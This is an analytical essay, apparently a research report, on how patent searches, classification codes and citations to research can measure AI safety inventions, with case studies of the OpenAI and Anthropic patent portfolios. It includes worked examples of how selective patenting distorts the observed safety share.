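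Keywords work better when they are concentrated in a few areas of research, because they are then more likely to name a research subject. A word found everywhere is probably a general term of praise. *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023) measured how widely terms were spread across research clusters, which are groups of papers linked by citations. AI papers mentioning reliability appeared in 15,103 clusters and those mentioning safety in 9,120, compared with 1,802 for explainability and 958 for fairness.

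A concept that people agree is important can still be a poor search term. *Trust Issues* (Probasco, Curlee and Toney, 2024) found that policymakers and researchers agree on the importance of six concepts: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Yet only about a third of the security papers in the 2023 check were about making AI itself secure.

Toney and Probasco also reduced the number of false results by keeping only the clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers contained one of the 13 terms. This left 18 clusters, and the titles of the central papers in each were all relevant to trustworthy AI. The cluster in which "safety" was the most common term was about testing neural networks. The method also finds papers that use none of the terms, because it selects them by their citations.

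Grouping by citation might not work as well on patents. The US Transformer patent cites almost no other patents, so citations between patents would do little to place it in a group. Citations from patents to research papers could be used instead, but they have other problems.

The clusters also show how changing vocabulary can distort a trend. From around 2017, the share of papers on adversarial attacks that contained at least one of the terms rose from 25% to 57%, so a keyword count would have exaggerated the subject's growth. The share rose from 42% to 63% in explainable AI and from 24% to 45% in federated learning. Patent applicants could easily change their wording in the same way a few years later.

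### A count of 28 patents

For *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) ran the same search on research papers and US patents. They looked for the phrases "human-centered AI," "ethical AI" and "responsible AI," with "AI" both abbreviated and spelled out.

The patent search returned 67 results. One researcher read them and removed 30, including some that matched only on phrases such as "responsible for AI." Two researchers then read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 37 and removed another nine whose main claims were about something else. That left 28 patents, a precision of 42%.

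The same phrases worked much better on papers. The researchers searched four conferences on computing and society, and kept 164 of the 190 full papers they read, or 86%. The conferences were chosen for their relevance, which accounts for some of the difference. But "responsible AI" is also the name of a research field, and academics have reason to use it to help others in the field find their work. An inventor gains little from the phrase, because an examiner looks at how the method works.

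The 28 patents are therefore a poor estimate of how many inventions serve responsible AI. The search would miss a program that corrects racial bias in lending decisions if its inventor wrote only about "error rates across groups." The count is an even poorer guide to safety in the narrow sense, because none of the search phrases mentions safety or control. Safety is also not among the six themes that Tahaei and colleagues identified in the papers, which were governance, fairness, explainability, human flourishing, privacy and security.

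### Safety, capability or both

A person reading a patent can usually tell whether it covers a safety helmet or a safeguard on an AI system. But some inventions are hard to label as safety or capability work, because the two often depend on the same methods.

Trea's *Explanation of inference steps*, a commercial listing for G06N 5/045 that still uses the code's old title, includes a patent granted to UMNAI in July 2025. The patent's title begins "Behavioral prediction and boundary settings, control and safety," so judging by its title, it is a safety invention. It also shows that the code can include methods for controlling AI as well as explaining it. Whether the patent fits the narrow sense of safety depends on the kind of system it is meant to control.

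The other is *Methods for Generating and Providing Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. According to the abstract, a program reduces an AI model's input data to a small number of separate factors and identifies which of them affect the model's output. If the model recognizes animals in photographs, such a method might show that its answer depends more on the snow in the background than on the animal. This is a safety invention in the broad sense because it makes a model easier to understand, but a search for "safety" in titles would miss it. If the description also presented the explanations as a way to raise the model's accuracy, it would be both a safety and a capability invention.

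The next table adds the Transformer and five hypothetical inventions.

| Invention | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UMNAI's control patent | Safety | The title names control and safety |
| Causal explanations | Safety, broad sense | It makes a model understandable |
| The Transformer | Capability | It is faster and more accurate |
| Training a chatbot on human preferences | Often both | People may reward useful answers as well as harmless ones |
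| A generator of deceptive inputs | Depends on its stated purpose | It can test a model or attack one |
| Several networks that vote on an answer | Often both | Voting can limit failures and raise accuracy |
| A camera that checks for safety helmets | Capability | The AI protects people from other dangers |
| Automatic braking | Depends on the driver | It may correct a person or an AI |

Training on human preferences shows why a patent's claims are sometimes not enough to identify an invention's purpose. In a typical version, people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The steps are the same whether the company told its raters to reward harmless answers or entertaining ones. A patent could claim every step without including those instructions, so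 a reader would have to look for the purpose in the description, where inventors may well give both.

A more general difficulty is that reliability overlaps with accuracy. The USPTO definition of G06N 3/045 mentions networks that work in parallel to increase "reliability or accuracy," as if the two were nearly interchangeable, and in everyday use they often are. A medical program that makes fewer mistakes is both more accurate and more reliable. If every reduction in errors counted as safety, most capability inventions would qualify. A stricter rule might require the patent to describe a particular failure and a way to prevent or limit it. Voting networks would then count as safety if the patent explained how the other networks take over when one fails, but not if it reported only a higher average score. This rule would, however, exclude some inventions that prevent real accidents simply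 by being more accurate.

Automatic braking in an ordinary car uses AI to protect people from a human driver's mistakes, while a similar system in a driverless car protects them from mistakes by the AI that drives. The two systems could have the same sensors, brakes and classification codes. Only the driverless car's system is a safety-relevant AI invention, unless the patent for the ordinary car's system also describes a way to make the braking AI itself more reliable. A company that sells the same system for both kinds of car might mention both uses in one patent.

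### How much of safety a search can find

Explainable AI is the easiest part of safety, in the broad sense, to retrieve. A researcher could take everything under G06N 5/045, add patents that use the words "explainable" or "interpretable" from the neighboring neural-network codes, and then remove patents on machine-fault alarms by hand. Defenses against deceptive inputs are also fairly easy to find under G06N 3/094, but they have to be separated from the attacks.

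Searches for privacy and fairness patents depend more on wording. "Federated learning" and "differential privacy" (a technique that adds random noise to protect individuals' data) are distinctive enough to use as search phrases. "Fairness" is reasonably specific within AI research, but in telecommunications it often refers to sharing a network's capacity among users, so the search would need to be limited to AI patents. Reliability has neither a code nor a useful keyword.

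Codes and keywords can't isolate patents on controlling advanced AI. The subject has no code of its own, and terms such as "control," "oversight" and "alignment" are common in other fields. More specialized phrases, such as "reward hacking" (when a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted), should return fewer wrong results, but they miss patents that don't use researchers' vocabulary. Research papers have been hard to sort this way too. None of Toney and Probasco's 18 clusters was mainly about the control of advanced AI. But the papers they studied ended in 2021, and their 13 search terms did not include "alignment," so their results don't show how much of this research existed.

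The alternative is to search a larger group of patents that should contain the relevant ones. Suppose that 50 of the roughly 14,100 language-model families WIPO counted for 2025 concerned control in the narrow sense. Someone reading at random would have to read an average of 282 families to find each relevant one. A language model could read all 14,100 quickly, but if it found 75% of the relevant families and wrongly accepted 2% of the others, it would return about 38 correct results and 281 wrong ones. A person could check those 319 in a few days, as long as the inventors had stated a safety purpose somewhere in the text.

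## Whether patents cite research on responsible AI

Inventors' wording and examiners' codes are poor guides to whether a patent concerns safety, so some researchers have started with research papers. Papers are easier to sort by subject than patents because several conferences are devoted to the ethics of AI. The researchers label the papers and then look up which patents cite them, as in the citation method for finding AI patents. They can find relevant patents this way even when the wording and codes don't indicate a connection to safety.

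The main studies of this kind cover responsible AI research, which deals with the ethical, social and legal aspects of AI, including fairness, explainability and privacy. It partly overlaps with safety research, mostly when safety is defined broadly.

### IBM's patent on biased chatbots

In January 2020 IBM applied for a patent on detecting bias in chatbots. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses the application as an example of how responsible AI research can reach a commercial invention.

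IBM's published patent application, *Bias Detection in Conversational Agent Platforms* (Rao, Tan and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of a customer who tells a chatbot, "My daughter works as a bartender and needs a credit card." The chatbot's response should not depend on whether the customer has a daughter or a son. IBM's system searches old chats for words that reveal protected attributes such as gender, race or religion. It replaces "daughter" with "son," estimates how much each word matters in both versions, and compares the results. If it detects bias, it triggers a change to the chatbot's model.

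In the granted patent *Unintended Bias Detection in Conversational Agent Platforms with Machine Learning Model* (Rao, Tan and colleagues, 2022), "daughter" has a weight of 0.15 and "son" 0.10, while the other words' weights stay the same. The system can also check whether customers who mention protected attributes are less satisfied with their chats.

This invention is relevant to safety in the broad sense, but its classification codes cover only language processing and information retrieval. It has no G06N code, so a search of the main AI section would miss it. Its references are more informative because they include "Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems," a paper from the 2018 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society.

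The front pages list ten other non-patent publications, including a blog post and several preprints, which a study of peer-reviewed papers could miss. None of the eleven has the asterisk that marks an examiner's citation, so IBM apparently supplied them all. US applicants must by law disclose documents they know are relevant to whether their invention can be patented. The citation therefore shows that IBM knew of the paper, but not that the paper gave the inventors their idea or that IBM has used the method in a product.

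### Counting the citations

In a study revised in January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues looked for patents that cite research on responsible AI. They collected about 680,000 papers from 1,771 companies with at least one US AI patent, and about 5.3 million from 100 leading US universities. The papers cover all subjects and date from 2010 to 2022.

To find papers on responsible AI, the researchers trained a classifier on 930 examples of such papers, mostly from three conferences on the subject, and 6,425 papers on other subjects. One part of the classifier uses the abstract and contributes 70% of the final score. The other uses the title and the name of the journal or conference and contributes 30%. For the citation analysis, the researchers added papers from the three conferences and papers that matched a list of more than 170 keywords.

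They then matched the papers with a database of 32.7 million citations from US patents to research. The database covers every field of science and patents going back to 1947, so most of the citations have nothing to do with AI. The table shows how many different papers the patents cited.

| Papers and patents | Responsible AI | Conventional AI | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company papers, all US patents | 88 | 7,532 | 26,970 |
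| University papers, all US patents | 396 | 15,236 | 140,508 |
| Company papers, AI patents only | 3 | 1,438 | 908 |
| University papers, AI patents only | 17 | 1,949 | 2,541 |

The last two rows come from a separate set of 141,770 AI patents. Only 22 of these cited any of the 17 university papers, and only five cited any of the three company papers. Among all US patents, 983 cited responsible AI papers from universities and 246 cited those from companies.

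Ahmed and colleagues conclude that companies have made limited use of responsible AI research in their commercial inventions. In a summary with the same title, Ahmed (2024) also suggests that companies may be giving this research too little attention or may lack the ability to apply it.

### Few papers to cite

The raw counts are hard to interpret because researchers publish far fewer papers on responsible AI than on conventional AI. Even if patents cited the same percentage of each, the count for responsible AI would be much lower.

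Patents cited about 38 conventional AI papers from universities for every one on responsible AI. If universities published the two kinds in the same ratio, patents would be citing both at the same rate. In their charts, Ahmed and colleagues compare organizations' output against a reference line of 40 to one. A university on that line would publish the two kinds in almost the same ratio as patents cite them.

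Among patent citations to company papers, the ratio is 86 to one. Leading companies publish proportionally less responsible AI research than leading universities do, so at least part of the larger imbalance comes from what companies publish rather than from what patent applicants choose to cite.

The classifier found 10,408 responsible AI papers whose authors all worked at universities. Dividing the 396 cited papers by that number gives a rough citation rate of 3.8%. But the 396 also include papers from the keyword and conference samples, and adding all 31,128 university papers from those samples to the total lowers the rate to about 1%. Counting papers with both university and company authors would lower either figure further. The rate for university papers on all subjects is 2.9%, so responsible AI could be above or below average.

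The classifier adds to the uncertainty. Ahmed and colleagues checked 500 randomly chosen papers and found that it had classified 92.4% correctly. But responsible AI papers are so rare that a random sample of 500 from the whole collection would contain only about one, so the test is weak evidence of how well the classifier recognizes them. Ahmed and colleagues repeated their comparison of companies' and universities' publications with keywords and with a language model, and the overall pattern was the same. They also found that they had slightly overcounted responsible AI papers among the citations because of the keyword sample, so the true numbers are probably a little below 88 and 396.

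The study's estimate of how many companies do responsible AI research also depends on the definition used. Of the 519 companies that publish on AI, the share involved in responsible AI research was 11.2% in Ahmed's 2024 summary and 34.5% in the 2026 revision. The higher figure counts any company with at least one responsible AI paper, while the lower one may have required several. The citation counts did not change between the two versions.

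### Too little time

The set of AI patents ends in 2018, the same year the sample of conference papers on responsible AI begins. A patent granted in 2018 was usually filed around 2016, before most of these papers existed. The classifier identified some earlier responsible AI papers that the patents could have cited. IBM's chatbot patent is too recent to be included in the set.

The numbers are consistent with this explanation. US patents through 2022 cited 2.6% as many university papers on responsible AI as on conventional AI, compared with 0.9% for the AI patents through 2018. The sets also differ in other ways, but the counts of three and 17 are very weak evidence about what companies do now.

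Even the larger dataset favors older subjects. Suppose patents start citing papers in the third year after publication, and 1% of papers get their first patent citation each year from then on. By the end of 2022, patents would have cited 8% of the papers from 2012 but only 1% of those from 2019. Conventional AI had a large literature by 2012, whereas much of the research on responsible AI is newer.

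Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their results may understate companies' use of responsible AI research. Ideas take time to reach products, and the data include only granted patents, not pending applications. They add that companies cannot patent every idea in the field and that patents do not always cite the research behind them. On the concern about delays, they note that some AI patents cite recent university papers on other subjects. These examples show that patents can cite new research quickly, but not that they do so often enough to make the comparison fair.

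### From papers to patents and code

Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, calculated the percentage of responsible AI papers that patents cite. They identified 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 by comparing abstracts with a list of keywords. They then searched for these papers in the references of US patents and in links to GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

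| Topic | Papers | Cited by a patent | Linked to shared code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 | 264 |
| Privacy | 538 | 40 | 283 |
| Accountability | 318 | 9 | 132 |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 | 121 |
| Sustainability | 115 | 9 | 60 |
| Total | 1,747 | 97 | 860 |

Patents cited 5.6% of the papers, while 49% had shared code. The 97 papers that patents cited also tended to be influential among academics, receiving 37% of all academic citations in the sample.

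The difference between patents and code is probably exaggerated. Septiandri and colleagues added 57,754 papers to their collection because those papers had public code. Papers with code were therefore more likely to enter the sample, so the 49% can't be taken as typical of responsible AI research.

Septiandri and colleagues report that papers take about one year to reach a code repository and more than eight years to reach a patent. Their statistical method allows for papers that patents may cite later, but their papers date from 2015 at the earliest and their patents end in 2022, so they could not directly observe much of what happens after eight years. The figure is still a reason for caution about the study by Ahmed and colleagues. If the typical delay is that long, by 2022 patents would not yet have cited most of the 2018 conference papers they will eventually cite.

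Septiandri and colleagues also describe responsible AI papers as reaching patents or code repositories at lower rates than papers in other fields, but their comparison can't support that claim. They report rates of 16.9% for computer vision and 18.7% for language processing, while their figures imply that 51% of responsible AI papers reached patents, repositories or both.

### Whether the two studies conflict

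Both studies found that patents cite only a small share of responsible AI papers. Their numbers are compatible, but their conclusions differ. Septiandri and colleagues emphasize that this research does contribute to patents and software, while Ahmed and colleagues emphasize how little of it appears in patents.

The 5.6% rate found by Septiandri and colleagues is higher than the 1% to 3.8% calculated from the study by Ahmed and colleagues, but the samples differ. Septiandri and colleagues relied heavily on leading journals and conferences and removed papers with fewer academic citations than years since publication. Patents tend to cite influential papers, so this selection should raise the rate.

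Neither study shows whether inventors neglect responsible AI compared with similar research. A better test would match each responsible AI paper with a conventional one from the same year and conference with a similar number of academic citations, then compare how often patents cite each group. Hötte and colleagues used a similar method when they compared matched patents to test the effect of green tags. If patents cited the responsible AI papers less often, differences in age and volume could not explain the gap.

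### Why companies publish this research

Companies might publish on responsible AI for regulatory or reputational purposes rather than to use the results in products. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Ahmed, Polidoro and Das, *Scientific Publications as Proactive Regulatory Strategy*, for this idea. A company might, for example, publish a paper on fairness to persuade lawmakers that it can manage the problem itself. Few patents might cite such a paper, but few would cite a useful paper that was only two years old either.

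The timing of publications could help distinguish between these explanations. A company that publishes to influence regulation should publish more as new rules approach, whether or not its products change. The 2026 working paper uses evidence from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

Other evidence suggests that companies' papers are not just for show. Half of the 50 most cited papers from the three responsible AI conferences have at least one author from a company. Companies also concentrate on explainability, privacy and fairness, which are closer to product development than human rights or moral philosophy are.

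IBM, Microsoft and Google publish much of the responsible AI research that comes from companies, and their patents also cite such research most often. Ahmed and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that doing the research helps a company use other people's findings. But the three companies are among the largest owners of AI patents under every method that Hötte and colleagues compared, so they would probably rank near the top for citations to research on almost any AI subject.

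Recruitment is another possible motive. In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Ahmed and Jia (2024) examined more than 8,700 companies and argue that competition for AI scientists pushes companies to commit to responsible AI principles. They studied public commitments, but the same pressure could encourage companies to publish research.

Regulation can also change what companies invent without the change showing up in patent citations. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025) describes a study of AI patent applications from 57 countries. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to European markets filed more patents on AI that needs less data and fewer on AI that needs a lot. An engineer who reduces a system's need for personal data because of the law may never read or cite a paper on privacy.

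### Safety work without a citation

There is even less evidence about safety in the narrow sense. Septiandri and colleagues removed "safety," "security," "robustness" and "controllability" from their search because the words were too common in AI research. They added sustainability, which includes AI's energy use. Ahmed and colleagues included "AI safety" and "human oversight" among their keywords, but they trained their classifier mainly on conferences about fairness, accountability and ethics, so it may have classified some technical papers on controlling AI as conventional research.

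Much safety research also appears outside peer-reviewed journals and conferences. Ahmed and colleagues mention Constitutional AI as an example of serious work by a company. The AI company Anthropic developed this method for training a model with written principles as well as human feedback. But they cite it as a preprint, and their data include only peer-reviewed papers. Even if a company trained all its chatbots with the method, patented an improvement and cited the preprint, the data would not include that citation.

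## What frontier AI companies patent and what they keep out of patents

A safety method can appear in patent data only if someone applies for a patent on it. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models rarely do. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* uses figures from the patent data company IFI Claims to report how many US patent applications on AI several companies filed in 2025.

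| Company | US applications on AI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 |
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |
| xAI | 0 |

Even if all 34 applications from OpenAI and Anthropic had concerned safety, they would have made up only 1.7% of the table's total. Because of the 18-month publication delay, IFI probably counted applications published in 2025, many of them filed in 2023 or 2024. DeepSeek and xAI may therefore have applications that outsiders can't see yet.

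The gap is just as wide in generative AI. WIPO credits Google's parent company, Alphabet, with 1,083 patent families from 2014 to 2025, 640 of them published in the last two years. OpenAI had 35 filings by late 2025.

### Why counts for one company differ

Other counts of OpenAI's patents are higher. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) finds 69 families. GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* gives 140 patents in 75 families at the top of the page, but 110 patents in 58 families further down. Lumenci lists 58 patents in 38 families. All three firms sell patent services, and their figures are more useful as leads than as settled facts.

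Some of the differences arise because new applications become public every week. Others arise because some counts are of documents and others of families, or because some use a looser definition of a family. PatentVest, for example, lists the US and international filings on ChatGPT's memory feature separately, although it describes them as the same invention. It estimates that OpenAI's families contain only 34 to 36 distinct inventions.

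OpenAI itself filed 49 of the 69 patent families that PatentVest counts for the company. The other 20 came with two companies it bought in 2024, the chip designer Rain and the database company Rockset. According to PatentVest, OpenAI filed no patents before mid-2022, so any patent in its name filed earlier came from another company's research.

Anthropic's portfolio depends even more on purchases. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* counted 61 patents in 18 families in September 2025 and classed 60 of them as acquired. GreyB also finds 18 families but only 39 patents, partly because it covers fewer countries. PatentVest reports that the oldest families came from IBM and have priority dates as early as 2016, five years before Anthropic's founding.

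### Safety patents that Anthropic bought

Judging by the titles in GreyB's list, six of Anthropic's 18 families concern safety in the broad sense:

- detecting adversarial attacks through decoy training
- training a question-answering system to avoid adversarial attacks
- mitigating statistical bias in AI models
- private transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned while protecting the original data
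- confidential AI training spread across several parties
- determining the rationale for a system's output

Lumenci classes all but one of Anthropic's patents as acquired, and PatentVest describes the exception as a patent for an AI agent that operates software. If both firms are right, Anthropic bought all six of the safety families that make up its one-third safety share. Counting patents by current owner would then attribute other companies' safety work to Anthropic and omit its own, such as Constitutional AI.

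The newest documents in GreyB's list fit the same pattern. All five US applications published in 2025 concern agents that operate software, and they may account for most of the seven in IFI's count.

Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by using the applicant named on the first publication instead of the current owner. However, a company that buys an application before it is published can still appear as the first owner.

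### Possible safety patents at OpenAI

PatentVest states that no OpenAI patent covers an alignment method. Its own descriptions, however, include several filings that could count as safety inventions.

| OpenAI filing | What it does, according to PatentVest | Is it a safety invention? |
|---|---|---|
| US2024362421A1 | Flags sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content | Yes, if its purpose is to screen a chatbot's answers; no, if it is to screen people's posts |
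| US12387007B2 | Removes personal information from text | Yes, if its purpose is to keep the information out of a model |
| US12406207B2 | Lets users build custom assistants and checks them against a policy before release | In part |
| US2025348183A1 and two related filings | Lets an agent operate a computer, with a safety layer that can block its actions | In part |
| US12547480B2 | Connects a chatbot to outside services after checking that they are genuine | In part |

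Depending on the answers to these questions, between zero and seven of OpenAI's own 49 filings (0% to 14%) are safety inventions. The closest to safety in the narrow sense is the agent's safety layer, which reads the AI's written account of what it is about to do and blocks the action if it looks dangerous. But the main purpose of the filings that describe this layer is to let an AI use a computer, which is a capability.

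PatentVest relied mostly on the patents' descriptions, so its summaries don't establish what the claims protect. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, a 2024 post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, reprints one granted claim, claim 10 of US11983488B1. The claim covers a method for generating and editing text that includes the step of "aligning the language model based on the output text using machine learning."

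A keyword search for "aligning" would therefore select this patent. The claimed training uses "outcome metrics", but the claim doesn't specify what they measure, which could be harmlessness or simply good writing. The method is for writing and editing text, so it is better classed as a capability invention. PatentVest's statement that OpenAI has no patents on making its models behave is still too sweeping, because this claim includes a training step that could serve that purpose.

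### Secrecy

Rivals can read a published patent even in countries where it has no force, whereas a trade secret requires no disclosure. A trade secret protects a method only until someone else works it out independently, but that could take years if the method runs on a company's own computers.

A company can choose between patents and trade secrecy separately for each part of an AI system. *IP in the Age of AI* (McCraw, Nolan and Glende, 2025), a law-firm presentation that weighs the two options, lists training data and a model's results among the components to consider protecting. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* says trade secrecy is often the most natural fit for private datasets but warns that such secrets are hard to enforce in court.

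OpenAI has few patents, which WIPO sees as a sign that the company still relies on trade secrets and speed. The patents mostly cover product features, such as code generation and text editing, rather than the basic design of models. PatentVest suggests that OpenAI patents what competitors can see and keeps the rest secret.

PatentVest's own list includes exceptions to the rule. One OpenAI patent covers a way to train a computer-using agent on unlabeled internet videos. Another filing covers training a small search model on examples from a slower one, and a third covers rewriting the captions of training images. Users would not see any of these steps. Secrecy is a plausible reason for the small number of patents, but the evidence for it comes mainly from outsiders interpreting what OpenAI filed.

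In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party does not make patent claims against OpenAI or harm the company or its users. The statement doesn't explain why OpenAI files so few patents, but a company that doesn't plan to sue gains less from owning them. It might still want some to use against a company that sues it.

### Speed

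A US patent often takes more than two years to obtain, and an AI company may have replaced the product by then. If a method will be useful only briefly, the engineers' and lawyers' time may cost more than the patent is worth.

Filing doesn't have to delay a product, though. PatentVest reports that OpenAI applied for its patent on Canvas, a writing tool, three days before releasing the tool. Four patents on the video generator Sora have a priority date one day before OpenAI announced Sora. The company can also get patents quickly when it wants to. IPKat found that nine of the 11 OpenAI patents and applications published by August 2024 were already granted, some within nine or ten months of filing.

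Some AI methods also last much longer than the products that use them. Google first filed for a patent on the Transformer in 2017, and developers still build language models on that design. Speed therefore better explains why a company would leave short-lived improvements unpatented than why it would have almost no patents at all.

### Infringement inside a model

To enforce a patent, the owner has to show that a rival uses the claimed invention. The owner of a patent on a button in a writing tool can check by opening the rival's product. But if the patent covers a way to train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, using the rival's chatbot would show only that it refuses them, and the rival might have trained it in a different way.

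Patent owners sometimes sue over technology hidden inside a model. OECD's *University of Tennessee Sues Anthropic for AI Patent Infringement* (2026) describes a case in which the university's research foundation alleges that Anthropic's AI systems infringe its patents on neural networks inspired by neuroscience. US courts can order a defendant to hand over internal documents, so an owner doesn't need complete proof before suing. But gathering the evidence is still likely to be slower and more expensive than for a visible feature.

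Some safety inventions are much harder to detect in a rival's product than others. Customers can see a parental control or a warning before an agent makes a purchase, but not a monitor that reads a model's internal signals for signs of deception. If companies patent mainly what they can detect in rivals' products, patents will overrepresent safety features that users notice relative to methods for controlling advanced AI.

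### Limits on patenting abstract methods

In 2025 the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, applied the *Alice* ruling on abstract ideas to machine learning patents for the first time, according to *AI IP Year in Review*. In that case, *Recentive*, it rejected patents on using ordinary machine learning to schedule television broadcasts and live events.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the USPTO has since expanded eligibility for AI inventions in some respects, through guidance from 2025. Foley & Lardner quotes the office's director, John Squires, warning that categorically excluding AI from patent eligibility would endanger American leadership in the field.

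European law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs as such from patenting, so an applicant has to show that the invention has a technical effect. A program that sorts text purely by its meaning may not qualify, which could be a problem for a filter that detects hateful or dangerous answers. A reader commenting on IPKat's post doubted that OpenAI's text-editing claim could succeed in Europe, because the claim doesn't specify what the "user instructions" are. The reader also argued that AI applicants would have to disclose their training data, which few would want to do.

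These rules can influence which inventions a company tries to patent, but they do not explain why OpenAI files so much less than Google, since both face the same US law. They also do not explain why DeepSeek had no AI applications in IFI's data, since it is based in China, where Foley & Lardner considers AI patents easier to obtain.

### Publishing instead of patenting

A public description of a method counts as prior art, meaning earlier knowledge that can prevent a later patent. OpenAI published its research on training models from human feedback without patenting it, according to PatentVest, so nobody can now patent what those papers disclosed.

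Companies may have more reason to publish safety research than capability research. If another company's chatbot causes a disaster, the public and lawmakers may turn against the whole industry, so a company can benefit when rivals copy its safety methods. It has no similar reason to help rivals build better products.

A company can publish a method and still patent it if it files the application on time, as Google did for the Transformer. OpenAI also published a paper and filed for a patent on content moderation. *A holistic approach to undesired content detection in the real world* (2024) describes a system for detecting sexual, hateful and violent content, self-harm and harassment. Its methods include checks on data quality and repeated selection of new training examples. PatentVest's summary of OpenAI's moderation filing lists most of the same categories and a similar training process,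 so the paper and the filing probably describe closely related work.

A safety paper is therefore weak evidence that a company chose not to patent the method. Someone would have to match papers with patent applications to find out how often companies publish and patent the same method.

### Companies that patent heavily

Google, which trains frontier models and competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, had 671 US applications on AI in 2025, and Microsoft had 585. Nvidia has 497 generative AI patent families, 333 of them published in 2024 or 2025. Secrecy, speed, the difficulty of detecting infringement and the law on abstract ideas affect these companies too, so none of these prevents heavy patenting.

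The difference probably has more to do with the companies' histories. Google and Microsoft sell many kinds of products and face rivals with large patent portfolios. Each can use its patents to bargain for licenses or respond to a lawsuit. They also have departments that routinely turn engineers' work into patent applications. A young company has few patents to bargain with and may prefer to spend its money on computing power.

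OpenAI seems to be moving toward the older companies' approach. GreyB counts four applications for 2022, 28 for 2023, 45 for 2024 and 56 for 2025. Its 2025 count is about twice IFI's 27, partly because GreyB counts worldwide. Some of the growth reflects more invention, but OpenAI filed no applications of its own before mid-2022, so it must also have changed its patent policy.

### How selective patenting changes the safety share

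The propensity to patent is the probability that an invention of a given kind leads to a published patent document. Suppose safety inventions make up a share *s* of all AI inventions, and capability inventions make up the rest. If the propensity is p_s for safety inventions and p_c for capability inventions, the safety share in patents is:

**observed share = s·p_s ÷ (s·p_s + (1 − s)·p_c)**

The table applies the formula to 1,000 inventions in two years. Inventors do the same research in both years but patent capability inventions less often in the second.

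| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety inventions | 100 | 100 |
| Capability inventions | 900 | 900 |
| Propensity to patent safety inventions | 1% | 1% |
| Propensity to patent capability inventions | 5% | 2% |
| Safety patents | 1 | 1 |
| Capability patents | 45 | 18 |
| Safety share in patents | 2.2% | 5.3% |

The true safety share is 10% in both years. The share in the patent data starts far below that and then more than doubles, although nobody has done more safety research. The increase could come from companies keeping more of their capability research secret.

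The relationship is simpler in odds, which here means the number of safety inventions divided by the number of capability inventions. Dividing the safety patents, s·p_s, by the capability patents, (1 − s)·p_c, gives:

**observed odds = true odds × (p_s ÷ p_c)**

In the first year, the true odds of safety inventions to other inventions are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Safety inventions are one-fifth as likely as others to lead to a patent, so the observed odds are 1 to 45. In the second year, they are half as likely as others to lead to a patent, and the observed odds rise to 1 to 18.

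If the ratio p_s ÷ p_c stays the same, a trend in patents is informative even when both propensities are low. Suppose the ratio remains one-fifth while the true odds that an invention concerns safety double from 1:9 to 2:9. The odds observed in patents also double, from 1:45 to 2:45. Safety then rises from 10% to 18% of inventions and from 2.2% to 4.3% of patents. If the ratio fell by half over the same period, the patent data would show no change.

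A stable ratio is enough to read a trend, but estimating the true share requires knowing the ratio's value. If safety makes up 2.2% of patents, the true share is 10% when inventors are one-fifth as likely to patent safety inventions as other inventions, 2.2% when they are equally likely, and 1.1% when they are twice as likely.

### When every company treats safety equally

The observed share can be wrong even if no company favors one kind of invention over the other. Suppose an established company patents 20% of its inventions and a young one patents 1%. Each company's rate is the same for safety and capability inventions, but the young company does more safety research.

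| | Established company | Young company | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety inventions | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Capability inventions | 950 | 800 | 1,750 |
| Safety patents | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Capability patents | 190 | 8 | 198 |
| True safety share | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Safety share in patents | 5% | 20% | 5.7% |

Each company's patents show its safety share correctly. In the combined data, however, the established company has 200 of the 210 patents, so the total mostly reflects that company's research. Across both companies, safety inventions are 42% as likely as capability inventions to lead to a patent.

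If frontier companies do proportionally more safety research than Samsung or Microsoft, real patent data have the same bias. Comparing each company with its own past would remove this part of the problem. But at seven applications a year, one more safety patent would change Anthropic's share by 14 percentage points.

### Whether the ratio is stable

Nobody has measured p_s or p_c for frontier companies, and there are good reasons to expect their ratio to change. OpenAI went from filing no patent applications of its own to filing dozens a year, mostly on product features. If its safety researchers continued to publish without patenting, OpenAI's ratio fell. SoftBank filed almost all of its nearly 3,000 generative AI patent families in 2023. If few of them concern safety, they lowered the ratio for the whole field.

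Other changes could lead to more safety patents. A law requiring chatbots to protect children would give companies a reason to develop visible safety features, which they can patent and check for in rivals' products. New companies that sell safety tools might patent them to attract investors. In both cases, safety patents could increase faster than safety research.

Changes in patent law might also affect capability and safety inventions differently. The 2025 US guidance emphasizes concrete technological improvements. An inventor can usually show that a model runs faster, but it may be harder to show that a model is less likely to deceive people in situations nobody has tested. Easier rules could therefore help capability applicants more, although safety applicants can often describe their methods as technical improvements too.

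A researcher could estimate part of the ratio by sorting a company's papers into safety and capability and checking which have matching patent applications. Repeating this for several years would show whether the ratio was changing for published research. The estimate would leave out inventions that the company kept secret, which are probably more often about capability. Because secret inventions have no patents, leaving them out would make the estimate of p_c too high.

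### The comparison with clean energy hardware

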